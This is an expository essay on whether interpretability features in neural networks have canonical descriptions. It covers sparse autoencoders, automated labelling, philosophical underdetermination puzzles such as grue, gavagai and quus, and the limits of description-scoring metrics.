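# Canonical descriptions of what an interpretability feature represents

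## What is a feature, and what does a description of it claim?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters, which a training procedure sets by repeated small corrections. Developers choose the procedure but not what the network learns from it, and the parameters are nearly unreadable. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how such networks compute their outputs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs.

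Interpretability researchers often isolate some internal unit of a network, which they call a feature, record which inputs make it react, and attach a few words to it, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". These words are the feature's description, also often called an "explanation" or "label". Several descriptions often fit the recorded reactions equally well. A canonical description would be the one singled out by some fact about the network or some stated rule. Whether features have canonical descriptions is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what a feature is and what a person claims by describing one.

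### Neurons, directions and latents

The simplest kind of feature is a single neuron, which is one of the numbers that a layer of the network computes. More generally, a feature can be any function that assigns one number to each input, which is what *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts as a possible unit. That number is the feature's activation on the input, and the feature fires when the activation exceeds some threshold. In an image classifier the input is a picture, and in a language model it is usually a token (a word or a piece of one) together with the text before it.

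Early work described neurons one at a time, and this worked well for some neurons. Barez and colleagues give an ideal example, a neuron whose activation is high whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and where changing that activation shifts the model towards or away from blue things. But many neurons react strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

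If a layer has $n$ neurons, their values on a given input form a vector $\mathbf{h}$ of $n$ numbers. A direction is another vector $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ of the same length that stays the same for every input, and its activation is the projection $\boldsymbol{\phi}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, a weighted sum of the neuron values. (A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.) An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition would make use of these extra directions, but it is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

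Nobody knows in advance which directions to look at. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an auxiliary network that proposes some. It takes the vector $\mathbf{h}$ from one place in the model and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few directions out of a large learned set:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_1,\dots,\mathbf{d}_F$ are the learned directions, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, and $f_i(\mathbf{h})$ is the weight on direction $i$ for this input. Each of the $F$ units is a latent, and the full set is the dictionary. The SAE computes the weights as $f_i(\mathbf{h}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{h} + c_i)$, with learned $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $c_i$, so a latent's activation is never negative and can be exactly zero. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a large sample of activations:

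$$\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long, without making the activations any sparser.

This version comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents. Although fewer than 300 were active on an average token, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. About 65 per cent of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Researchers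 also get different dictionaries when they change the dictionary's size or the starting point of training.

The training objective doesn't include verbal descriptions, so each latent comes out of training as just an index number and a direction. Someone has to work out afterwards what it represents, if anything.

### The unit and what it stands for

Templeton and colleagues use "feature" for the units of a sparse autoencoder and also, a page earlier, for the meaningful concepts that a network represents. A philosopher of cognitive science collected older examples of this ambiguity in the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In a 2020 paper, Olah and colleagues wrote that features "are connected by weights", which treats them as parts of the network, but also described neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features are in the image.

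The essay's remedy is a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is whatever inside the system does the representing, and the content is what it represents, much as the lines on a map differ from the territory. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It defines content as the task-relevant external condition that a vehicle represents, which makes sense of the vehicle's causal interactions with other vehicles. The clearest usage reserves "feature" for the vehicle.

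In the Golden Gate case, the vehicle is latent number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, and the proposed content is the bridge. The number identifies the vehicle exactly, so an experimenter can look up its direction, measure its activation, or steer with it (set its value and watch the output change) without any view about what it represents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) discusses cases where researchers can locate a property and manipulate it reliably but cannot say in human terms what distinction it encodes.

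Some definitions combine the two senses. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space associated with a concept, whose activation predicts and causally affects the concept's presence. Under that definition, a unit with no associated concept is not a feature. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and treat whether it means anything as an empirical question. The geometric definition is better for asking about canonical descriptions, because the other assumes that the feature belongs to a concept.

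A description also does not uniquely identify a latent. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed short labels that human experts had written for 722 latents from two language models, and found that distinct latents, sometimes in different layers, had the same label. Seventy of the latents also had a note, and 39 of those notes qualified the label with words like "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". The annotators seem to have used the labels as shorthand for something more complicated.

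### Writing and testing descriptions

Language models write nearly all the descriptions for dictionaries of this size, a procedure called auto-interpretation. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) credits the basic method to Bills and colleagues, who proposed it for neurons in 2023; other groups then applied it to SAE latents. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released an open-source version in July 2024. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small and old language model, would cost about $1,300, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods.

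The procedure starts by running the model over a large body of text and recording the feature's activation at every token. The software keeps passages that contain high activations and marks the tokens where they occur. In one set of EleutherAI's passages, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A language model then reads the passages and describes what the marked parts have in common. The obvious description for this set would be "idioms".

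The description depends on which passages the describing model is given. EleutherAI found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations were too narrow and did worse on weaker ones, while descriptions based on passages sampled from the whole range did better. More recent work often combines the two approaches. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the describing model up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations.

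To test the description, a second language model receives it with some new passages and predicts whether the feature fires on each one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 passages where the feature fires and 50 where it does not, all from articles that the describing model never saw. A harder set contains passages where the feature is inactive but another latent with a similar direction fires. Two models, one from Qwen and one from Mistral, each write descriptions and test the other's.

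Descriptions need to be tested on new passages because a description can fit quirks of the examples it was written from. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore insist on separating the data used to write descriptions from the data used to test them. In *Jumping Ahead*, however, the model predicted activations on the same sequences it had used to write the descriptions, so the results are weak evidence of how well those descriptions fit new text. Several formulas can turn the predictions into a score.

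The pipeline ends with one description per feature mostly because the prompt asks for one. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the prompt asks for a single sentence, and the describing model always picks the most probable next token. A different sentence might have scored as well. *SAGE* (2025) does somewhat better, since its agent drafts several hypotheses about a feature and tests them over repeated rounds before it settles. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a judge model to filter features together with their reference descriptions, and instructs it to accept a list of terms only if they describe "one unified local property". This filter may well be sensible, but it sets a standard for good descriptions before anyone has looked at the feature.

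Passing the test supports a fairly modest claim about a description. In Oikarinen and colleagues' terms, the description is a human-readable approximation of the function from inputs to the feature's activation. People usually mean more than that. Templeton and colleagues wanted to show both that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that changing the activation produces matching behaviour. Joshi and colleagues note that auto-interpretation aims to show that the feature corresponds to the named concept, but the evidence shows only that the description predicts activation on held-out text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) similarly argues that success in labelling a feature does not show that the label captures its computational role. So the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" can be a prediction of when a latent fires, a claim about what the latent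 does to the output, or a claim about what it represents, and good evidence for the prediction may not establish the other two.

### Six pictures, three descriptions

Oikarinen and colleagues compare scoring formulas using a toy example with a test set of six pictures: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey and flamingo. A unit fires on only the first three, which is recorded as 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The description "pet" fits perfectly, while "dog" is too narrow because it misses the cat, and "animal" is too broad because it includes the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

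"Dogs or cats" also fits. The two descriptions are extensionally equivalent over these six pictures, meaning that they apply to exactly the same ones. "Common household animals", which is not among the candidates in the original example, fits just as well.

Oikarinen and colleagues mark "pet" as the ground truth, which is justified because they invented the unit and stipulated that it activates only on pets. But they define "pets" as "dogs or cats", which treats two of the three rival descriptions as one. This doesn't matter for comparing scoring formulas. In a real network, however, no one has stipulated what the unit responds to, and the recorded activations would look the same under all three descriptions.

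The choice of description matters because the candidates predict different responses to untested pictures. A hamster should make the unit fire if "pets" is right but not if "dogs or cats" is right, and a feral cat should do the reverse. A tame python is a pet but hardly a common household animal, so it would distinguish those two descriptions. Using a description to predict how the network will respond to such pictures therefore depends on having chosen the right one.

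A feature's description can be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a latent that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, described as concerning web development instructions. Texts written to match that description did not activate the latent. Texts written from a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart and some of its objects, activated it strongly. Another latent was described as "third-person singular verbs", but its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

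### A fact to find, or a choice to make

In both of those cases, a few new inputs were enough to expose a bad description. New inputs may not always do so, and that raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether some fact about the network makes "pets", "dogs or cats" or "common household animals" the right description of the unit, regardless of who is describing it or why. The second is which description to adopt if there is no such fact, or if nobody can find it.

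Failing to find a fact doesn't mean there is none. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them will not tell them apart, but a magnet will. Someone without a magnet is left with a set of hypotheses that their evidence cannot separate, which Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, even though one filing was magnetised all along. Something similar happened in research on small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. According to Barez and colleagues, one team published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023, a second team offered a rival account in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. The early disagreement was not evidence that the networks lacked a definite algorithm.

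The pet unit could be like the filings, in that a future experiment would separate the descriptions. Or perhaps nothing in the network corresponds to the difference between "pets" and "dogs or cats", in which case no experiment will help. Philosophers have long asked what makes a mental representation stand for cats rather than cat-shaped things (an example from Williams and colleagues), and have developed theories of content to try to answer that question.

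Reasons for using a description can be confused with reasons for thinking it correct. "Pets" is shorter than "dogs or cats", which is some reason to write it on the label. Its brevity is a reason to think that the network represents pets only if brevity has some connection with what networks represent, and that needs a separate argument. Williams and colleagues keep the two questions apart when they discuss a related problem, how to divide a network into parts. They doubt that there is one true division, yet they still rank divisions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A person could take the same view of descriptions, or could believe that the unit has exactly one correct description and still use a cruder one because it is more convenient for the task.

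## In what senses can two descriptions be equivalent?

"Pets" and "dogs or cats" apply to the same pictures among the six in the toy test, but only "pets" applies to a hamster. Other pairs of descriptions match on many more inputs, and some match on every possible input. How far two descriptions match determines whether further tests could ever help us choose between them.

### From the test set to meaning

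In the weakest sense, two descriptions are equivalent if they apply to the same inputs in the test set, even if they differ on other inputs. For example, "pets" and "dogs or cats" are equivalent in this sense if the only animals in the test set are pet dogs and cats, although only "pets" applies to a pet hamster.

Two descriptions can also agree on every input the model will ever process. Suppose an animal shelter takes in only injured wild birds and unwanted pet dogs and cats, and runs an image classifier on photographs of its own animals. "Pets" and "dogs or cats" then have the same extension over every photograph the classifier will process. More photographs from the shelter won't distinguish the two descriptions, but a researcher can still do so with a picture of a hamster from elsewhere.

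Agreement on all possible inputs is a still stronger form of equivalence. "Triangular" means having three angles and "three-sided" means having three sides, but a closed figure with straight sides always has as many angles as sides, so no such figure could fit one description and not the other. This depends on what counts as an input, though. A careless drawing in which two of the three lines don't meet has three sides and only two angles, and an image classifier will accept it as input. If the inputs are all closed figures, only another kind of evidence could distinguish the descriptions, such as evidence that the network finds corners and never traces edges.

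Some descriptions are equivalent up to a swap of labels. Take a circuit with two input wires and one output wire, each at either high or low voltage, where the output is high only if both inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the circuit computes AND. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, it computes OR, since the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. This case differs a little from the others, because with the labels held fixed, AND and OR disagree on two of the four possible inputs. Each describes the circuit correctly only under its own labeling. Measuring more voltages can't determine which labeling is right, although facts about what the wires connect to might.

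Directions in a network raise a similar problem. Reversing a direction $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ to $-\boldsymbol{\phi}$ flips the sign of every activation but loses no information, so "high means praise" and "low means criticism" may describe the same direction. This is less of a problem for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, because a latent at zero adds nothing to the reconstruction, so zero is a natural candidate for "absent".

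The strongest kind of equivalence is sameness of meaning, as with "bachelor" and "unmarried man". Synonymous descriptions differ only in their wording.

### Counting the rivals

Suppose a unit could receive $N$ different inputs and either fires or does not fire on each. There are $2^N$ possible extensions. A test of $n$ inputs settles $n$ of the answers, so the number of extensions that agree with the results is

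$$2^{N-n}.$$

Add a hamster, a feral cat and a tame python to the six pictures that Oikarinen and colleagues used, and let these nine be all the inputs there are. Then $N=9$, $n=6$, and $2^3=8$ extensions survive. Each of them has a description in fairly ordinary words:

| Hamster | Feral cat | Tame python | A description that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | pet dogs or pet cats |
| no | no | yes | pet dogs, pet cats or pet snakes |
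| no | yes | no | dogs or cats |
| no | yes | yes | dogs, cats or pythons |
| yes | no | no | common household animals |
| yes | no | yes | pets |
| yes | yes | no | dogs, cats or hamsters |
| yes | yes | yes | pets, or cats of any kind |

Testing the unit on the hamster eliminates four rows whatever the result. Testing it on the feral cat eliminates two more, and the python leaves a single row. Each new test halves the number of remaining rows, but real networks have far too many possible inputs for this to help much. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ passages exactly ten tokens long, so a table covering them all would have about $2^{10^{47}}$ rows. Testing a hundred passages reduces that exponent by only a hundred.

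In the table, each untested picture is in exactly half of the surviving extensions, and this holds for any $N$ and $n$. If all the survivors count equally, the six results give no information about whether the unit will fire on the hamster. Anyone who expects it to fire must already favour some extensions over others.

These figures count only extensions. There are even more rival descriptions, because one extension can have several, such as "triangular" and "three-sided". But when $N$ is large, most extensions have no description shorter than a list of their members, and nobody would propose them. It is hard to say what is wrong with these extensions, even though excluding them seems sensible.

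### Grue

In work published in 1946 and 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word, "grue", to show how two descriptions can fit all the evidence so far and still disagree about future cases. Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* defines an object as grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time $t_0$, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before $t_0$. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they disagree about the emeralds that people will first examine after $t_0$.

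So the argument exploits agreement on the test set, and what it leaves open is the extension on new cases. It is tempting to reject "grue" because its definition mentions a time. Goodman's response, which Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, retells, was to introduce a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue and observed or green and unobserved. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before $t_0$, and otherwise bleen". Which word mentions a time therefore depends on which words a speaker starts with. (Judgements of simplicity depend on vocabulary in much the same way.)

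One popular reply appeals to counterfactuals. An emerald that someone has examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue. Frank Jackson and Peter Godfrey-Smith have each built an account of induction on this difference. Jackson's requires the reasoner to know such counterfactuals, whereas Godfrey-Smith's only requires them to be true.

A defender of "grue" can assert the opposite, that if nobody had examined the emerald, it would have been blue and so still grue. Warren distinguishes two versions of this symmetry objection. In the first, the defender really believes that the colour of emeralds depends on observation. That is a disagreement about physics, and everything else people know about light and minerals counts against the defender's belief, so rejecting it does not beg the question.

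In the second version, the defender accepts all of ordinary physics but judges similarity between possible situations differently. Philosophers usually evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the possible situations most similar to the actual one, and this defender ranks a situation where the unexamined emerald is blue as more similar than one where it is green. Warren replies that such a person no longer means the same thing by "would". The new usage also causes a practical problem. Let $t_0$ be the start of 2020, and suppose a miner digs up an emerald in 2021. The defender infers that it is blue, then looks and sees that it is green.

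Warren's answers seem right about emeralds, and the counterfactual reply works even better for a trained network. Once training is over, a unit's activation depends only on the input and the parameters, so putting a picture in the test set cannot change how the unit responds to it. That rules out any description that mentions testing. But "dogs or cats" doesn't mention testing, and neither does a description that lists the untested pictures one by one, so the counterfactual reply doesn't rule out any of the table's eight rows. Scorzato notes that no solution to Goodman's broader puzzle has won wide acceptance since the 1955 book.

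### Hearts and kidneys

Examining the next emerald can decide between "green" and "grue", but some descriptions agree on every actual case. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, suggested that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps alike in extension, because every animal that has one organ also has the other, though the phrases differ in meaning. A complete inventory of the world's animals would fix the extension and still leave open which of the two phrases somebody had in mind.

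"Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" describe the same actual animals, but they differ when we consider animals that don't exist. A creature with a heart and no kidneys is possible, so "necessarily, all creatures with a heart are creatures with a kidney" is false, while "necessarily, all creatures with a heart are creatures with a heart" is true.

Quine discussed this sort of test, using "bachelor" and "unmarried man" as his example, and found it unsatisfactory. On the reading he considered, "necessarily" applies only to statements that are true by virtue of their meanings. Using the word to explain sameness of meaning therefore assumes much of what needs explaining.

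His complaint has less force when the question is about a feature. To separate "has a heart" from "has kidneys", an experimenter can write a paragraph about an invented animal with a heart and no kidneys, give it to the model, and measure the feature's activation. This requires no theory of necessity. However, no invented figure would separate "triangular" from "three-sided".

### Gavagai

Quine's later example has that stronger form. In Quine (1960), *Word and Object*, a linguist is translating an unknown language from scratch. Speakers assent to "gavagai" when a rabbit is in view, so the linguist translates it as "rabbit". But the word might instead apply to brief temporal stages of rabbits, or to undetached parts of rabbits. Any scene that contains a rabbit also contains a rabbit stage and undetached rabbit parts, so speakers would assent to the word in the same scenes under all three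 translations.

As words for objects, "rabbit", "rabbit stage" and "undetached rabbit part" have different extensions, since an ear is an undetached rabbit part but not a rabbit. As descriptions of whole scenes, they have the same extension. A feature in an image classifier receives whole scenes, so all three descriptions would apply to exactly the same possible inputs. This leaves open what the word means, and in particular which objects it refers to. According to Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, Quine reasoned that the rival schemes make nearly the same sentences true, and concluded that there is no fact about which scheme is correct.

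A linguist can't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit stage" by pointing to a rabbit, pointing again a minute later, and asking "is this the same gavagai as that?" The answer should be yes if the word means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit stage", but the reference article *Quine Willard van Orman* explains that the linguist first has to translate the local word for "same". A rival translation turns the question into "is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?", to which the answer is also yes. Quine claimed more generally that one could rearrange all the sentences of a speaker's language, pairing sentences that are in no plausible sense equivalent, without changing any of the speaker's dispositions to speak. The swap between AND and OR is a small example of this.

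Another reply defends the linguist's first guess. Quine observed that the linguist assumes the speakers are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. This assumption is reasonable for people, who have bodies like ours and similar reasons to care about rabbits. Researchers make a comparable assumption when they give a network's feature an everyday human label, but they have much less to support it.

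### Quus

Saul Kripke's puzzle, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, concerns a person who has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the person has always used "plus" for a different function, quus, which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are less than } 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

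If a person has always used "plus" to mean a function that matches addition on every sum they have done so far but gives 5 for 68 + 57, then 5 is the answer to "68 plus 57" that is consistent with their past usage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke admits that this suggestion is wild but insists that if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and the puzzle is to say which fact.

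The problem closely resembles grue, since plus and quus agree on every sum the person has done so far. *The Kripkenstein Paradox* (Yablo, 2011) explains how the two differ. Goodman asks why people should expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue. Kripke asks why the word "green", as someone uses it, should not already be true of unexamined blue emeralds. Everyone in Kripke's example accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but it is an open question whether the person's word "plus" stands for the function that gives that result, and so which answer to a new sum is correct by the person's own standard.

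A natural candidate for the missing fact is a disposition, since the person would have said 125 if asked earlier. The sceptic responds by redefining quus so that it agrees with addition on every number the person could ever handle and differs only on larger ones. Simon Blackburn answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a disposition covers more cases than those in which it is actually displayed. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri too, although nobody could get it there intact. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of object, whereas a person who could add arbitrarily large numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.

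Boghossian's objection is a good one about people, but it is weaker against a network with a fixed maximum input length, because the network's parameters determine an output for every input it can take, including those nobody will ever run. A second difficulty applies fully to networks. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. Their dispositions alone don't settle whether they are adding badly or computing some other function perfectly. Warren argues that the relevant dispositions are people's stable responses in normal conditions, such as when they are sober and alert. His critics ask how a definition of "normal" could exclude every rival function without mentioning what the person means. Similarly, if a unit labelled "dogs" fires on a wolf, the firing may be a mistake, or the right description may have been "dogs or wolves". Philosophers call this the disjunction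 problem.

David Lewis held instead that some properties and functions are more natural than others, and that the more natural ones are better candidates for what somebody means. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because it does one thing for small numbers and another for large ones. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. It is also unclear how Lewis's idea would apply to the pet unit. "Dogs or cats" is a disjunction, but being a pet depends on human customs, so it is hardly a natural property either.

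### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

A question is underdetermined when one answer is right but the evidence is consistent with several. It is indeterminate when no answer is right because there is no fact of the matter. Grue is a case of underdetermination, at least as regards the emeralds, because those dug up after $t_0$ will have some colour that anyone can discover by looking.

Quine made a stronger claim about translation. In the preface to *Word and Object*, he wrote of "a certain systematic indeterminacy", on the grounds that only people's dispositions to respond to publicly observable stimulation could justify matching one meaning with another. Kripke's sceptic reaches a similar conclusion while allowing more evidence. The sceptic grants the person perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour that might be relevant. If the person still can't find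 anything that favours plus over quus, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists.

Both arguments depend on a view about which facts could determine meaning. Quine counted only outward responses, so he had no basis for choosing between rivals that agree on every stimulus. If the computation inside the speaker or the network also counts, it may support one rival over another. Some philosophers go further and hold that facts about meaning are basic, so a complete list of all the other facts might not reveal them. Kripke thought this reply was desperate because it leaves the nature of such facts a mystery.

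The sceptic's generous assumption is nearly true of neural networks, because a researcher who has the parameters can read every one of them and run the network on any input. The disagreement over the hamster is therefore only a case of underdetermination, which one more test would resolve. But if two descriptions still fit equally well after researchers had taken account of every possible input, the whole internal computation and the training history, only someone who regards content as a further, irreducible fact could maintain that one of them is correct.

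## Can scores and new test inputs separate rival descriptions?

Researchers usually choose between descriptions of a feature by scoring them. Nearly all scoring formulas compare the same two lists of numbers, so two descriptions that produce the same list get the same score. New test inputs can break some of these ties.

### How the scores work

Oikarinen and colleagues put the existing scores into a single framework, which they call NeuronEval. It starts with a set of test inputs. The first list is the activation vector $\mathbf{a}$, whose $i$-th entry is the feature's activation on input $i$. The second is the concept vector $\mathbf{c}_t$, whose $i$-th entry is the probability that description $t$ applies to input $i$. These probabilities can come from a dataset that already has labels, from human raters (the entry is then the fraction who think the description applies), or from a language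 model. A metric $M$ turns the two lists into one score:

$$\text{score}(t) = s_M(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{c}_t)$$

Evaluations from 19 earlier studies, on both vision and language models, fit this form.

The simplest metrics first convert both lists to ones and zeros. An activation becomes 1 if it exceeds a chosen threshold, and a concept entry becomes 1 if it is at least 0.5. Let $|\mathbf{a}|$ be the number of ones in $\mathbf{a}$, and let $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}$ be the number of inputs with a one in both lists. Then

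$$\text{recall} = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{|\mathbf{a}|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{|\mathbf{c}|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{|\mathbf{a}|+|\mathbf{c}|-\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}}.$$

Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the description covers. Precision is the share of the inputs covered by the description on which the feature fires. IoU, or intersection over union, divides the number of inputs in both groups by the number in at least one. (Some papers swap the names of the first two, because they treat the feature as a classifier for the concept.)

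The formula depends on the description only through its concept vector $\mathbf{c}_t$. If two descriptions $t$ and $t'$ have the same concept vector, then $s_M(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{c}_t)=s_M(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{c}_{t'})$ for every feature and every metric. A better formula of this kind therefore can't help us choose between extensionally equivalent descriptions.

For example, the pet unit fires on the first three of the six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), so $\mathbf{a}=(1,1,1,0,0,0)$.

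| Description | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dog or cat | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

IoU correctly singles out "pet" from the four candidates Oikarinen and colleagues considered, which were "dog", "cat", "pet" and "animal". They conclude that IoU can "unambiguously determine the correct concept". But if "dog or cat" is added as a candidate, it ties with "pet" on all three metrics.

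Breaking the tie requires something other than the two vectors. One existing method, MILAN, measures how similar a description is to a reference description written by human workers. A score like this could easily rank "pet" above "dog or cat". Oikarinen and colleagues reject the approach because it assumes that each neuron has a single correct description in words, which they doubt for many real neurons. Some respond to several unrelated things, and others to graphical patterns that have no name. The reference descriptions also don't solve the original problem, because MILAN's workers wrote them after looking at the pictures that activated the neuron most. A worker who saw two dogs and a cat would have had to choose between "pet" and "dog or cat" with no more evidence than anyone else.

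### When a language model is the judge

Two descriptions tie only if their concept vectors are identical. When a language model supplies the vectors, descriptions that apply to the same inputs may still get different entries because of their wording. Suppose the model returns 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for "dog or cat" but 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 for "pet", where the 0.3 is for a monkey, because a few people keep monkeys as pets. The correlation with $\mathbf{a}$ is then 1 for "dog or cat" and about 0.98 for "pet". This gap comes from the higher score for the monkey, so it is not evidence about which description is right for the unit.

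How a test is built can also affect its scores. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia had cut the passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation is on the ninth token in 91.3 per cent of the passages where the feature fires. Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, regardless of the description. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on firing and non-firing passages) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

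Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in the non-firing passages were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be reliably ahead. But a second rule, which only counts the marks regardless of position, scored 0.969.

None of this shows that the language models ignored the descriptions. In the few passages where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. Chen also had another model predict activations on ordinary text cut at random places. The average correlation was 0.331 when the model had the right descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among the features, so the descriptions carry information about the features. But a shuffled description is very easy to distinguish from the right one, and the result doesn't show whether the scorer could reliably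 separate two descriptions that nearly agree.

### Too broad and too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for metrics. The Missing Labels Test takes the concept vector of a correct description and changes each 1 to 0 with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test changes random 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. They ran the checks on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric's score had to fall noticeably for more than 90 per cent of the units in every version of the tests.

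Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed the Extra Labels Test, as expected from the table, where "animal" has perfect recall. Precision failed the Missing Labels Test for the same reason that it gives "dog" a perfect score.

Most of the other failures involve features that rarely fire. Suppose a feature fires on 100 inputs out of a million, and a description covers those 100 plus another 100. Its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, is 0.9999, but its IoU is 0.5. Since sparse autoencoders are trained to have latents that fire rarely, accuracy is a poor metric for them.

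The choice of test inputs also matters. Correlation passed the Extra Labels Test when the inputs were a uniform random sample, but failed when half of them came from the strongest activations. OpenAI's 2023 study of neurons, by Bills and colleagues, sampled inputs this second way, and Templeton and colleagues used a related score for the latents of Claude 3 Sonnet. Scores like these are weak evidence that a description isn't too broad.

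The sanity checks help reject "dog" and "animal", but they work by changing the concept vector. Replacing "pet" with "dog or cat" doesn't change the vector, so even the five metrics that passed can't distinguish these two descriptions.

### Good scores on random networks

A description can score well even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomized models, then used a language model to describe 100 latents from each autoencoder and score the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the original and randomized versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models,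 and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in an earlier study of a one-layer model.

As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the high scores on random models come from regularities in the text. A random network still turns the same token into a similar pattern of activity each time, so a latent can respond to a single word, and a description that names the word will be accurate. The latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, the latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

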